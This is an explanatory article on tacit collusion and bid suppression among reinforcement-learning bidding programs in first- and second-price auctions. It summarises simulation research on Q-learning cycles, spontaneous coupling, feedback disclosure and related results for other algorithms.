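# Tacit bid-rigging and auction collusion among learning agents

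## What does it mean for bidding programs to collude without an agreement?

Companies now leave much of their bidding in online auctions to software, some of which learns by trial and error which bids are profitable. When such programs bid against each other thousands of times, they can settle on bids that benefit all the bidders and reduce the auctioneer's revenue, even though nobody told them to cooperate and they exchange no messages. Economists call this tacit collusion. It troubles competition authorities because their rules deal mainly with agreements between people. Much of the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers can see every bid and know exactly what each program was built to do.

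### Auction formats and where programs bid

The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions. In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so each bidder wants to win by as little as possible, and their best bid depends on what they expect the others to bid. In a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects only whether they win, not what they pay, so they can't do better than to bid what the item is worth to them.

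In a procurement auction, sellers bid to supply a buyer and low bids win, as when a city invites offers to resurface a road. Collusion among the sellers raises the price rather than lowering it.

Display advertising is the main setting in which programs bid repeatedly. When a web page loads, an auction lasting a fraction of a second decides whose advertisement appears. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, estimated that the New York Times website alone sells more than 25 million slots a day, even at one advertisement per page. No person could bid at that pace, so advertisers use tools that the auctioneer supplies, that a third party sells or that they build themselves. Google used second-price auctions for display advertising in its Ad Manager until 2019, then switched to first-price. Wholesale electricity markets are more complicated repeated procurement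 auctions, in which generators offer power for each hour or shorter interval and the market operator usually buys from many of them at once.

### Two bidders and nineteen possible bids

Banchio and Skrzypacz use an example small enough to check by hand. Two bidders each value an item at 1 and can bid any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95. If they tie, each wins half the time.

Suppose they meet once, in a first-price auction, and both plan to bid 0.30. Each expects to earn half of 0.70, or 0.35. But a bidder who raises their bid to 0.35 wins for certain and earns 0.65. The other can respond with 0.40, and so on up the grid until both bid 0.95 and each earns half of 0.05, or 0.025. A bidder who then goes lower wins nothing. Neither can gain by changing only their own bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the bids in this one-shot equilibrium are the competitive benchmark.

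The same result follows more simply in the second-price auction. Every bid on the grid is below 1, so winning is always profitable, and bidding 0.95 gives the best chance of winning whatever the rival bids.

| Bids | First-price payoffs | Second-price payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.95 | 0.025 each | 0.025 each |
| Both 0.30 | 0.35 each | 0.35 each |
| 0.35 against 0.30 | 0.65 and 0 | 0.70 and 0 |

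In the first-price auction, a pair of 0.90 bids is also an equilibrium, although Banchio and Skrzypacz describe 0.95 as the only one. Each bidder earns 0.05 at 0.90 and would earn the same by moving up to 0.95. No lower pair of bids is an equilibrium, so the benchmark is hardly affected.

The same numbers apply to procurement when two suppliers with no costs each ask for a price between 0.05 and 0.95. Competition drives both down to 0.05, where each earns 0.025 on average. If both asked for 0.70, each would earn an average of 0.35.

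Both bidders would therefore be fourteen times better off at 0.30 than at the benchmark, and in a single auction they cannot stay there. Repetition changes this, because a bidder can make today's bid depend on what the rival did yesterday. Suppose each bids 0.30 for as long as the other does, and switches to 0.95 for good after any departure. A bidder who departs in a first-price auction earns 0.65 once and 0.025 in every later auction, instead of 0.35 each time. Whether that is worth doing depends on the discount factor γ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a bidder gives to the next auction's payoff relative to the present one. Staying at 0.30 pays if

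0.35/(1 − γ) ≥ 0.65 + 0.025γ/(1 − γ),

which holds once γ reaches 0.48. In the second-price auction the one-time gain is 0.70 and the threshold rises to about 0.52. For bidders who meet many times a day γ is close to 1, so in theory low bids are sustainable in both formats. The theory does not tell us whether a program that starts out knowing nothing would ever find its way to them.

### Agreements, tacit collusion and bids that are merely low

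In law, bid-rigging means a conspiracy. Under the OECD's procurement guidelines (2025), it occurs when companies that should compete conspire, typically in secret, to raise prices or lower quality in a bidding process. The U.S. Department of Justice describes it as competitors agreeing in advance who will win.

Using software to carry out such a conspiracy does not change its nature. Trod and GBE, two online sellers of posters and frames, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK marketplace and used pricing software to do it. The British competition authority ruled on the case in 2016. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) classifies it as traditional price-fixing and lists tacit collusion through autonomous learning as a separate concern.

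Tacit collusion involves no agreement. In the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018), the term covers competitors who coordinate their strategies without communicating, "by recognising their mutual interdependence", and antitrust rules generally do not cover such conduct. The word "recognising" describes two managers better than a program that keeps a table of nineteen numbers. Economists often use a stricter test that does not depend on anyone's state of mind, under which rivals collude if they hold prices or bids at a jointly profitable level and punish whoever departs from it. The bidders that respond to any departure from 0.30 by bidding 0.95 would meet this test.

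Bids can also be low because a program stopped learning too early, or because it may have tried the better bid only when it happened to lose. Here, "bid suppression" means any bidding below the competitive benchmark, whatever the cause. (The OECD and the Justice Department use the phrase for an agreement among competitors that some of them will not bid at all.) Two programs bidding 0.30 show bid suppression, but whether they are colluding in the strict sense depends on what each would do if the other raised its bid. The whole subject is sometimes called "tacit bid-rigging", which is also loose because bid-rigging implies an agreement, and here there is none.

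Bidders can also collude with different bids by taking turns at winning, which is called bid rotation. Conspirators arrange the turns in advance, but in principle rivals could also develop the pattern tacitly, as long as each can see who won last time. In the second-price version of the example, the bidder whose turn it is bids 0.95 and the other bids 0.05. The winner pays 0.05 and gains 0.95, so each averages 0.475 per auction, the most that two bidders can extract on this grid. The waiting bidder has almost no reason to cheat, since the best deviation is to tie at 0.95 for an expected gain of 0.025. In a first-price auction, the winner would have to keep their own bid low, say at 0.10 against 0.05, and the waiting bidder could then gain 0.85 by bidding 0.15. Banchio and Skrzypacz also conclude, from the theory of repeated games, that rotation should be easier to sustain in second-price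 auctions. However, rotation requires memory, which the simplest learning programs lack.

### How a Q-learning bidder learns

Most of the research uses Q-learning, a method that the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. It is simple enough to analyse, and more sophisticated systems build on it. The program keeps one number for each possible bid b, written Q(b), which is its running estimate of the total payoff, present and future, that follows from making that bid now. After each auction it revises the number for the bid it has just made:

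Q(b) ← (1 − a)Q(b) + a[r + γ max Q]

Here r is the payoff from the auction just ended and γ is the discount factor. Max Q is the highest number in the program's table, used as an estimate of the value of continuing from the next auction. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. This version has no states, so the table doesn't record who won the last auction or what the rival bid.

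Banchio and Skrzypacz's main simulations use a = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. With these values, suppose both programs bid 0.30 in a first-price auction and Q(0.30) is 35, the highest number in the table. If the program wins, r is 0.70, the term in brackets is 0.70 + 0.99 × 35 = 35.35, and the new estimate is 0.95 × 35 + 0.05 × 35.35 = 35.0175. If it loses, r is 0 and the estimate falls to 34.9825. Wins and losses are equally frequent, so the estimate stays around 35, the discounted value of earning an average of 0.35 per auction. Two programs that always tied at 0.95 would end up with an estimate of 2.5.

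The other eighteen estimates stay the same, even if they are out of date. A program that always took the highest-rated bid might therefore never discover a better one. To prevent this, designers add exploration, which means the program picks a bid at random with a small probability, usually written ε. They often shrink ε over time, so that the program experiments often at first and hardly at all later. They can also set every estimate unrealistically high at the start. Each bid the program tries then earns less than its estimate, so the estimate falls and the program moves on to bids it hasn't tried.

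The program can learn through exploration that outbidding a rival is profitable, but it learns this slowly. Suppose the estimate for 0.35 is 34 when the program tries that bid against a rival still bidding 0.30. It earns 0.65, the term in brackets comes to 35.30, and the estimate rises to 34.065. If nothing else changed, the program would need 29 such wins before its estimate for 0.35 exceeded its estimate for 0.30.

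Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that, under suitable conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment. A rival that is also learning makes the environment unstable, because the payoff from a given bid changes as the rival's bids change. No general theorem guarantees that two Q-learners will converge, let alone to the Nash equilibrium, so researchers run the programs to see what happens.

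### The pricing experiment behind the concern

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) turned this from speculation into a research field, though it studied shop prices rather than auctions. In its experiments, two Q-learning programs sold competing products to simulated customers. Each program chose among fifteen prices, from slightly below the one-shot equilibrium to slightly above the monopoly price. A lower price drew more customers but did not capture the whole market.

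Unlike the bidder just described, each of these programs stored the two prices from the previous period. It kept a separate set of estimates for each of the 225 possible price pairs, 3,375 numbers in all, so it could learn a conditional rule, such as charging a high price after a high price and a low one after a cut.

Calvano and colleagues measured profit above the competitive level as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, with 0 for full competition and 1 for perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average share ranged from 70 to 90 percent, and it was 85 percent in the experiment they examined most closely. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) gives "roughly 70%" for this study, which is the bottom of that range. The share fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent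 with four.

High profits alone would have been weak evidence of collusion. An earlier simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had found that Q-learners restricted output even when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Because punishment was impossible under those conditions, Calvano and colleagues suspected that the programs had failed to learn rather than colluded. They therefore added a deviation test. Once a pair of programs had settled into stable behavior, they forced one to cut its price for a single period to the level that would maximize its immediate profit, then let both return to their learned strategies.

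After one program was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its own price in the next period. Prices then returned to their earlier level, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program forced to cut was worse off over time than if it had never deviated. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering, which is hard to explain as a mechanical drift back to rest. Nisan and Zerah attribute this behaviour to the forward-looking term in the Q-learning rule, which lets a program learn that a price cut now leads to a spell of low profits.

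Each program also did nearly as well as it could against the other. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, neither could have gained by changing its strategy, and the average shortfall was around 0.2 percent. This matters because a firm would soon replace software that kept prices high by making mistakes.

The experiment's main weakness is how long the programs took to learn. At a middling setting they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or years if a period lasts a few minutes, although prices began to rise well before that. That delay is less reassuring in advertising, where a bidder in 5,000 auctions a day would get through 850,000 in under six months. The programs' learning was also largely specific to one partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit share dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered in less than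 a tenth of the original learning time.

Calvano and colleagues also ran their programs without memory, and profits were then only slightly above what the coarse price grid would produce by itself. This fits the strict definition of collusion well, because a program that cannot remember a deviation cannot punish it, and so it competes. But the bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction also had no memory, only a single table of nineteen numbers each, and they settled on an average bid of 0.24, against a benchmark of 0.95.

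## Why do Q-learning bidders end up with low bids in first-price auctions?

Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated each auction format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run, using the memoryless programs described above. The programs' estimates all started unrealistically high, so each program tried every bid early on. They explored very little after that, because the chance of a random bid began at 2.5 percent and shrank so quickly that each program made only about 125 random bids per run.

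Average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price auctions and 0.24 in the first-price auctions. The second-price runs all ended at the competitive benchmark. The first-price runs ended at a wide range of bids, but the two programs in each run ended on the same bid. A program that kept losing would earn nothing, and would eventually learn that it could earn more even by bidding 0.95.

With so few random bids, the programs may have stopped exploring before they learned to outbid each other. Banchio and Skrzypacz checked this with a run of 100 million auctions in which the exploration rate stayed at 0.1 percent. The second-price bidders still bid 0.95 most of the time, and the first-price bidders still mostly bid much less. However, the first-price bidders no longer settled on one pair of bids and instead moved among several low pairs. The stable bids in the main runs probably come from a cycle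 that stopped when exploration died out.

### The cycle, step by step

If two programs tie at a bid b for long enough, their estimates for it approach

Q(b) = (1 − b) / (2(1 − γ)),

the discounted value of earning (1 − b)/2 in every auction. This is 35 for a bid of 0.30 and 32.5 for a bid of 0.35.

Suppose programs A and B both bid 0.30. A occasionally tries 0.35 and wins, which raises its estimate of that bid's value. Once the estimate passes 35, A switches to 0.35. B then loses every auction, and each loss lowers its estimate for 0.30 by about 0.0175. If B's next-best estimate is 34, B abandons 0.30 after 58 losses.

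B then searches for a better bid. If it bids lower, it keeps losing, and if it bids 0.40, it wins, but then A starts losing and searching. The search pauses only when both make the same bid. Suppose they meet at 0.35, where each earns 0.325 on average. A's estimate for 0.35 rose to almost 36 while B was losing, and it now falls towards 32.5. A's estimate for 0.30 is still 35, because A hasn't made that bid since both programs were making it. After about 600 auctions, the estimate for 0.35 drops below 35, and A goes back to 0.30. B's estimate for 0.30 is also out of date, at about 34, so B is drawn back to 0.30 too.

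Returning to low bids takes some luck. If A tries 0.30 while B is still bidding 0.35, A loses and lowers its estimate for 0.30. If both try 0.30 at once, each earns a payoff of 0.35 and they tend to stay there. They may also meet at some other low bid. In one run that Banchio and Skrzypacz traced, both programs were bidding 0.20 while their estimates for 0.25 and 0.30 slowly rose. When these exceeded the estimate for 0.20, the programs briefly searched other bids, then matched again at 0.30. Banchio and Skrzypacz concede that the behaviour of two nineteen-number tables is hard to describe precisely, and they offer the cycle as an intuition drawn from simulations, not a proof.

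### Why second-price bids don't come back down

Much of this could also happen in a second-price auction. One program can learn that outbidding its rival is profitable, the rival then loses and tries other bids, and the old estimates for low bids remain. But bidding no higher than necessary to win increases the winner's profit only in a first-price auction.

The payment rule matters most when bids are high. Suppose both programs are bidding 0.95 and B drops to 0.30. In a second-price auction, A earns 0.70 by staying at 0.95 and can't do better, so it has no reason to follow. In a first-price auction, A earns only 0.05 by staying but would earn 0.65 by bidding 0.35. It therefore learns to bid one step above B, and the next tie is likely to be at a low bid.

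Banchio and Skrzypacz tested three other explanations. One was that the second-price auction might be easier to learn because 0.95 is a dominant strategy there, meaning that it is the best bid whatever the rival does. To test this, they ran auctions in which the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids. Once the winner's own bid carries any weight, there is no dominant strategy, and the best reply to any bid below 0.95 is one step higher. Yet the programs still always reached the benchmark when the price was close to the second-highest bid, and they reached it less and less often as the winner's own bid gained weight. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite trend, but the formal result and the results for pure first-price and second-price auctions support the one given here.) Dominance does not easily explain such a gradual change.

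More profitable bids might also be harder to find in a first-price auction. When both programs bid 0.35, all twelve higher bids earn more in the second-price format, but only the six from 0.40 to 0.65 do in the first-price format. Banchio and Skrzypacz removed this difference and got nearly the same results. They let the programs explore only one step above or below their current favourite bid, so one of the two options was profitable in either format.

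Another possibility is that second-price bidders never come across a pair of low bids. The paper tests this by starting both programs at 0.40 with ten times the usual initial exploration. The second-price bidders climbed back to the benchmark, while the first-price bidders stayed low. The paper shows only one run of each, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

To test their own explanation, the researchers added an artificial downward pull. With a probability that shrank over time, each program chose the lowest bid whose estimate was within 0.3 of the best. Second-price bids then tended to end below the benchmark as well. This shows that a downward pull is enough to produce low bids, but not that it produces them in an ordinary first-price auction. Still, it's the only one of the four explanations that the tests support.

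### Reserve prices and extra bidders

The programs would earn most by tying at 0.05, but they rarely settled that low. Early in learning, each program faces a rival whose bids are close to random, and against random bids, 0.50 wins about half the time and 0.05 only about 5 percent of the time. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation by adding bids between −0.30 and 0, which can never win and so let a bidder sit out. A bid of 0.05 then beat a random rival almost 30 percent of the time, and the programs settled on the most profitable pairs of bids more often, which left the auctioneer worse off.

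A reserve price, the minimum at which the seller will sell, has a similar side effect. With a reserve of 0.20, first-price bids roughly followed the original distribution with the part below 0.20 cut off. Bidding below the reserve became a way to sit out, which helped the programs find the lowest bids that could still win. The reserve limited how far revenue could fall but did not make the bidders compete.

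Adding a third learning program made bidding somewhat more competitive. With a discount factor of 0.99, some first-price runs now ended with bids of 0.95. Those competitive runs disappeared when the discount factor was raised to 0.999, although average bids remained higher than with two programs.

They also added an outside bidder that bid at random between 0 and 1 and did not learn. Two programs colluding perfectly against it would both bid 0.50, but most runs ended at 0.60 or 0.65. Banchio and Skrzypacz conclude that this significantly reduces the gains from collusion, which seems too strong. The pair's joint profit at a common bid b is b(1 − b), so at 0.60 or 0.65 they still make 91 to 96 percent of the maximum. The auctioneer does earn much more, about 0.7 on average, but largely because the outsider often forces the price up.

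In all these variants, the second-price bidders stayed at the benchmark. When one bidder valued the item at 1 and the other at 0.83, first-price bids were still low, and second-price bids clustered around the lower of the two values.

### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, built a theory around the out-of-date estimates. Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain if neither did. Two players each have $2 and can invest it in a common pool or keep it. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. With g = 1.8 the payoffs are:

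| | Other invests | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| Keep | 3.80 | 2.00 |

Keeping the money is always better than investing it, yet Q-learners without memory spent most of their time investing when g was high. They went through the same kind of cycle as the bidders. While both programs invest, occasional experiments with keeping reveal its payoff of 3.80, and eventually one program switches. The other program then earns only 1.80 and soon switches too.

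Each program's two estimates change at different speeds because it revises only the estimate for the action it just took. With an exploration rate of 10 percent, it takes its preferred action in 95 percent of rounds and the other action in 5 percent. Once both programs keep their money, the estimate for keeping falls quickly, while the estimate for investing barely moves and still reflects the time when both were investing. Both programs therefore return to investing at about the same time, and neither learns what investing is worth against a rival that keeps its money. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs explore independently, but their estimates move together because each one's payoff depends on what both do.

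They proved that, in a continuous approximation where both programs start with the same estimates, the cooperative outcome exists only if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). For g = 1.8, this limit is two-thirds, far above the 10 percent or less that researchers normally use. They also proved that a program that revises all its estimates at the same speed will learn the dominant strategy, as long as its rivals keep trying every action.

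Coupling can also occur in second-price auctions when bidders choose which auctions to enter. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers and three search keywords, one for each advertiser's brand and one neutral. The programs chose only where to bid and always bid their true value, so entering all three auctions was the dominant strategy. In more than half of the 50 runs, both advertisers ended up doing so. In 18 runs, however, each stayed out of the auction for the other's brand keyword, which raised both advertisers' expected payoffs from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

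Banchio and Mantegazza regard coupling as a form of collusion because its outcomes look like those of a market where rivals punish each other. Coupling does not meet the strict definition of collusion, though. The program that raises its bid ends up worse off for a while, but only because its rival is searching for a winning bid. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, which had memory, learned to respond to a rival's price cut itself.

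There is also some dispute about whether the low bids would last. Banchio and Skrzypacz write that the cycle can continue forever if exploration never stops. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, proved that for a class of games including both auction formats, Q-learners without memory end up at the Nash equilibrium in the long run if they keep exploring at a small, constant rate. (Banchio and Mantegazza's approximation treats each update as vanishingly small, which may be why their cooperative outcome can be permanent.)

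But reaching the equilibrium can take an extremely long time. Xu and Zhao found that the time needed grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises, and they attribute this to exploration of unprofitable actions. In the first-price example, a program that tries 0.95 at random against a rival at 0.30 earns 0.05. The learning rule then adds 0.99 × 35 for the future, which pulls the estimate for 0.95 towards 34.7, although bidding 0.95 permanently would be worth 5 at most. When a bidding war later brings the program to 0.95, the bid earns less than estimated and the program goes back to lower bids. When Xu and Zhao stopped even one of the two programs from exploring unprofitable actions, both reached the equilibrium in a manageable time.

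The distinction may not matter much to an auctioneer. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's longest run, the low bids lasted 100 million auctions, which would take a bidder in 5,000 auctions a day about 55 years.

### Telling bidders what would have won

If out-of-date estimates keep bids low, the auctioneer can try to keep the estimates current. In the main simulations, each program learned only the result of its own bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz also ran first-price auctions in which each program saw its rival's bid afterwards and used hindsight updating, which revises the estimate for every possible bid based on what that bid would have earned.

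Suppose both programs are bidding 0.35 and their highest estimate is 35. The future term in the learning rule, 0.99 × 35 = 34.65, is now the same for every bid, so the bids differ only in their immediate payoffs. A bid of 0.30 would have lost, so its estimate moves towards 34.65. The estimate for 0.35 moves towards 34.975 on average, and the estimate for 0.40, which would have won outright, moves towards 35.25. The programs therefore raise their bids rather than return to 0.30. Bids climbed one step at a time until most of the 500 runs were close to the benchmark, many of them at 0.90, where another step up gains nothing. Random bids occasionally sent both programs lower, after which their bids climbed again. Xu and Zhao showed that with hindsight updating, bids can settle only at the Nash equilibrium, even without exploration.

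Google made a similar disclosure when it moved Ad Manager to first-price auctions. In *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners*, Bigler (2019) announced that buyers would receive "the minimum bid price to win after the auction closes". With two bidders, both the winner and the loser can work out the other's bid from this figure. According to Google's release notes (2019), the switch happened in October, and the last few percent of Ad Exchange traffic followed by December. Banchio and Skrzypacz say the disclosure fits their results well.

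The disclosure isn't evidence that Google had a collusion problem. Bigler presented it as a way to help buyers decide when to bid higher. He also reported that first-price auctions had left publishers' total revenue unchanged or slightly higher on average over several months of testing, apparently before buyers received the new information. The tests showed nothing like the fall from 0.95 to 0.24, although a few months may be too short for the cycle to develop, and real advertisers use many different tools.

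Banchio and Mantegazza worked out how little an auctioneer needs to reveal in auctions where truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. Each bidder only needs to see what outcome every alternative bid would have brought. For a single item, the minimum bid to win is enough. This minimum is harder to define when several bidders can win together, because what one bidder needed to bid depends on the others. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) compares several definitions, and in one of its examples a natural definition makes bidders overcorrect, so their bids oscillate.

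The reason for revealing so little is that programs with memory could use the same information to collude. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders might switch to programs that store recent bids and respond to them, and that disclosure could then backfire. Their *Market Design for AI Algorithms* adds that seeing the winner's bid makes it easier to punish a rival for raising its bid.

Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues found an effect of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, which simulated three Q-learning advertisers with different values competing for two slots on a search page. Each winner paid the next-highest bid per click. With full information, the programs remembered everyone's previous bids and also used hindsight updating. Hiding rivals' bids raised the platform's revenue by 22 percent. This doesn't contradict Banchio and Skrzypacz's result, because the auction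 format, the bidders' values and the use of memory all differ. Together, the two results mean that an auctioneer can't tell whether disclosure will raise or lower bids without knowing something about the bidding programs.

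## Does the result hold for other bidding programs and other auctions?

The bidders in the 2022 simulations were two copies of one program with identical settings, and each valued every item at 1. Real advertisers use a variety of tools, and a page view is worth more to them when the reader is likely to buy something. Researchers have since varied the programs, the values and the type of auction. The underbidding often weakens or disappears under these changes, but not always.

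### Different settings and different opponents

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, repeated the two-bidder first-price auction with the same nineteen bids, in 100 runs of 500,000 auctions. With the original settings, they got the same low bids. When both Q-learners had a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.99, they bid closer to the competitive benchmark. When both started with every estimate at 0 instead of 100 and exploration was fixed at 2.5 percent, their bids reached the benchmark. Fixed exploration alone can't explain this, because programs that combined it with high starting estimates kept returning to low bids. Bichler and colleagues suggest that high estimates make low bids more stable, but don't test this.

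Bids also rose when the two Q-learners' settings differed, and they rose significantly when a Q-learner faced a program called Exp3. Exp3 gives each bid a probability and picks bids at random according to those probabilities. When a bid earns a payoff, Exp3 divides the payoff by the bid's probability and raises the bid's weight according to the result. A payoff of 0.35 from a bid with a probability of 5 percent therefore counts as 7. This makes up for how seldom Exp3 tries the bid, so on average it learns about all bids equally fast. The low bids found in 2022 depended on uneven learning, which may be why Exp3 avoids them.

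Two Exp3 programs quickly reached the Nash equilibrium, and a Q-learner facing Exp3 reached it more slowly. Bichler and colleagues got similar results with Thompson Sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for the average payoff of each bid. Before each auction, it draws one number from each distribution and makes the bid with the highest draw, so it keeps trying bids whose payoffs are still uncertain.

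The exception was UCB1, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the average payoff of bids it has rarely tried. Two copies of it bid low, much as the original Q-learners did. Some Q-learners also stayed below the benchmark when they faced UCB1 or a simple program that usually makes the bid with the best average payoff so far. Bichler and colleagues' conclusion that combinations of different algorithms "always converge" is therefore too strong. It is also plausible that identical programs would bid against each other, since many advertisers may use the same vendor's tool with its default settings.

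They also let values vary. Three bidders each drew a new value between 0 and 1 before every auction, and each program kept a separate table for each possible value. In equilibrium, a first-price auction of this kind brings in 0.496 on average. The Q-learners with the original settings brought in 0.506, Exp3 0.497 and Thompson Sampling 0.494. If the bidders had colluded by halving their equilibrium bids, revenue would have been about 0.25. So the same Q-learners that bid so low for an item of fixed value showed no sign of bid suppression here, although the presence of a third bidder may be part of the reason.

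### Return on investment and the switch to first-price auctions

First-price auctions can bring in less money even if nobody colludes. Advertisers usually give a budget to a specialised bidding firm and judge the firm by its return on investment, which is profit divided by cost. Suppose an item is worth 1. Winning it at 0.25 instead of 0.50 raises the profit by half, from 0.50 to 0.75, but triples the return, from 100 to 300 percent. A firm that maximises its return will therefore bid low and accept losing more auctions.

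Bichler and colleagues calculated equilibrium bids for a first-price auction with two bidders, values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reserve price of 0.05. A bidder with a value of 1 bids about 0.50 to maximise profit but only 0.25 to maximise return. In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value remains the best strategy for both kinds of bidder. With three return-maximising bidders, equilibrium revenue was 0.344 in the first-price auction and 0.502 in the second-price auction, and programs using Exp3 learned to bid accordingly. The difference shrinks as more bidders join.

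These bids are low, but not below the competitive benchmark for bidders with this objective. An auctioneer who assumed the bidders were maximising profit could mistake the low bids for collusion. Bidding firms keep their objectives confidential, so it is uncertain how much of the real market this describes. The model also averages the return over individual auctions, which gives very cheap wins a lot of weight. An advertiser who compares a campaign's total profit with its total cost would give them less.

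Data from advertising exchanges don't settle the matter. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Alcobendas and Zeithammer in which bids fell after a switch to first-price rules, and a trade-press report that linked a $5 million loss at the exchange PubMatic to its switch. Google reported steady or slightly higher revenue in its own tests. Falling bids are weak evidence of collusion, because even competitive bidders should bid less than their full value once they have to pay what they bid. Bidders also took time to adapt. Those who at first kept bidding their full value would have raised revenue temporarily, and the later decline could look like growing collusion.

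Revenue is also hard to compare. Exchanges switched at different times, which may have moved advertisers from one exchange to another, and advertising budgets change with the season and the economy. Above all, researchers can't see what each slot was worth to the bidders, so they can't calculate the competitive benchmark.

### A thousand runs with ten settings

Rawat's *Designing Auctions When Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) varied many settings at once. In the March 2026 version, the main Q-learning experiment had ten factors with two levels each, including the auction format, the number of bidders (two or four), the discount factor (0 or 0.95), the reserve price (0 or 0.5), and whether programs used hindsight updating. In this kind of experiment, called a factorial design, the researcher runs many combinations of settings and estimates the average effect of each factor, and of each pair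 of factors, across all of them. Rawat ran a balanced half of the 1,024 possible combinations twice each, for 1,024 runs of 100,000 auctions. Every bidder valued the item at 1 and could bid any multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1.

Average revenue at the end of the runs was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21.3 percent.

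These averages include many runs unlike those of 2022, such as those with four bidders or with programs that ignored the future. Rawat's published coefficients allow a closer comparison. They code each factor as −1 or +1, so the estimated difference between the formats for two bidders with a discount factor of 0.95 and no hindsight updating is

2 × (0.003 + 0.0276 − 0.0215 − 0.0193) ≈ −0.02.

The four numbers are the effect of the first-price format itself and the adjustments for two bidders, patient bidders and no hindsight updating. First-price revenue is thus about 0.02 lower than second-price revenue, while in 2022 it was 0.71 lower. By the same coefficients, revenue is about 0.69 in first-price auctions and 0.71 in second-price ones. Two bidders on this grid should bid at least 0.8 in a first-price equilibrium, so Rawat's programs still suppress bids somewhat, but far less than those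 that averaged 0.24.

Exploration may be part of the reason. The 2022 programs each made about 125 random bids in a million auctions. Rawat's programs began by bidding entirely at random and cut the share of random bids to 1 percent over the first 90,000 auctions. A program that explored by picking bids at random made roughly 19,000 or 45,000 random bids, depending on the schedule. That much exploration keeps the estimates for unused bids up to date and leaves fewer auctions at the end in which out-of-date estimates could pull bids down. Rawat found that the shape of the schedule made little difference, but every schedule started with full exploration, so the experiment did not test exploration as light as that of the 2022 programs.

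Other differences could also have narrowed the gap:

- A discount factor of 0.95 is well below 0.99, and Q-learners with lower discount factors reach the equilibrium much sooner.
- Half the runs had a reserve price of 0.5, which ruled out sales at very low prices.
- The regression combines factors only in pairs, so it would understate a collapse in revenue that occurs only when three or four conditions coincide. It explains 42 percent of the variation in revenue, and a statistical test indicates that it misses real differences between combinations.

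Revenue in the second-price auction was about 0.71, compared with 0.95 in the 2022 study, because Rawat's grid includes a bid of 1, the full value of the item. If one bidder bids 1, the other earns nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to bid high. The winner then pays a low price despite bidding the maximum. The 2022 grid avoided this by stopping at 0.95.

This may also explain why Rawat's conclusion changed. The 2023 version reported 427 trials in which first-price bids averaged about 20 percent below the item's value while second-price bids matched it, and it recommended second-price auctions. That version measured the winning bid, which in a second-price auction isn't what the seller receives, whereas the 2026 version measures revenue. The first-price result barely changed, from roughly 0.80 to 0.82, but the second-price advantage disappeared.

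The findings on hindsight updating conflict. In 2022, it brought first-price bids close to the benchmark. But according to Rawat's coefficients, programs that updated only the bid they had made raised revenue by 0.035 in first-price auctions and 0.112 in second-price auctions. The 2023 version had found that updating only the bid made worsened the first-price shortfall, so the labels may have been swapped in the later analysis. If so, first-price revenue in the comparison above would be about 0.06 higher than second-price revenue instead of 0.02 lower. The gap of 0.71 does not reappear in either case.

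### Bandits and budget pacing

Rawat also tested programs that learn differently and bidders whose values change. Two of the programs were contextual bandits, which estimate how much each bid will earn given current information, such as a signal of the item's value, and don't plan for future auctions. One, LinUCB, favours bids with uncertain payoffs, and the other uses a form of Thompson Sampling. In the last two experiments, the programs scaled their bids up or down to make a fixed budget last, which is called budget pacing. In one experiment, they multiplied the scale by a factor after each auction. In the other, a controller adjusted it in response to accumulated over- or underspending.

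| Bidding program | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | First-price relative to second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | 0.819 | 0.813 | +1% |
| Q-learning, changing values | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11% |
| LinUCB | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19% |
| Thompson Sampling | 0.486 | 0.532 | −9% |
| Pacing by multiplication | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9% |
| Pacing by controller | 4,109 | 3,193 | +29% |

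The revenue for pacing programs is the total over 1,000 auctions, with values on a different scale.

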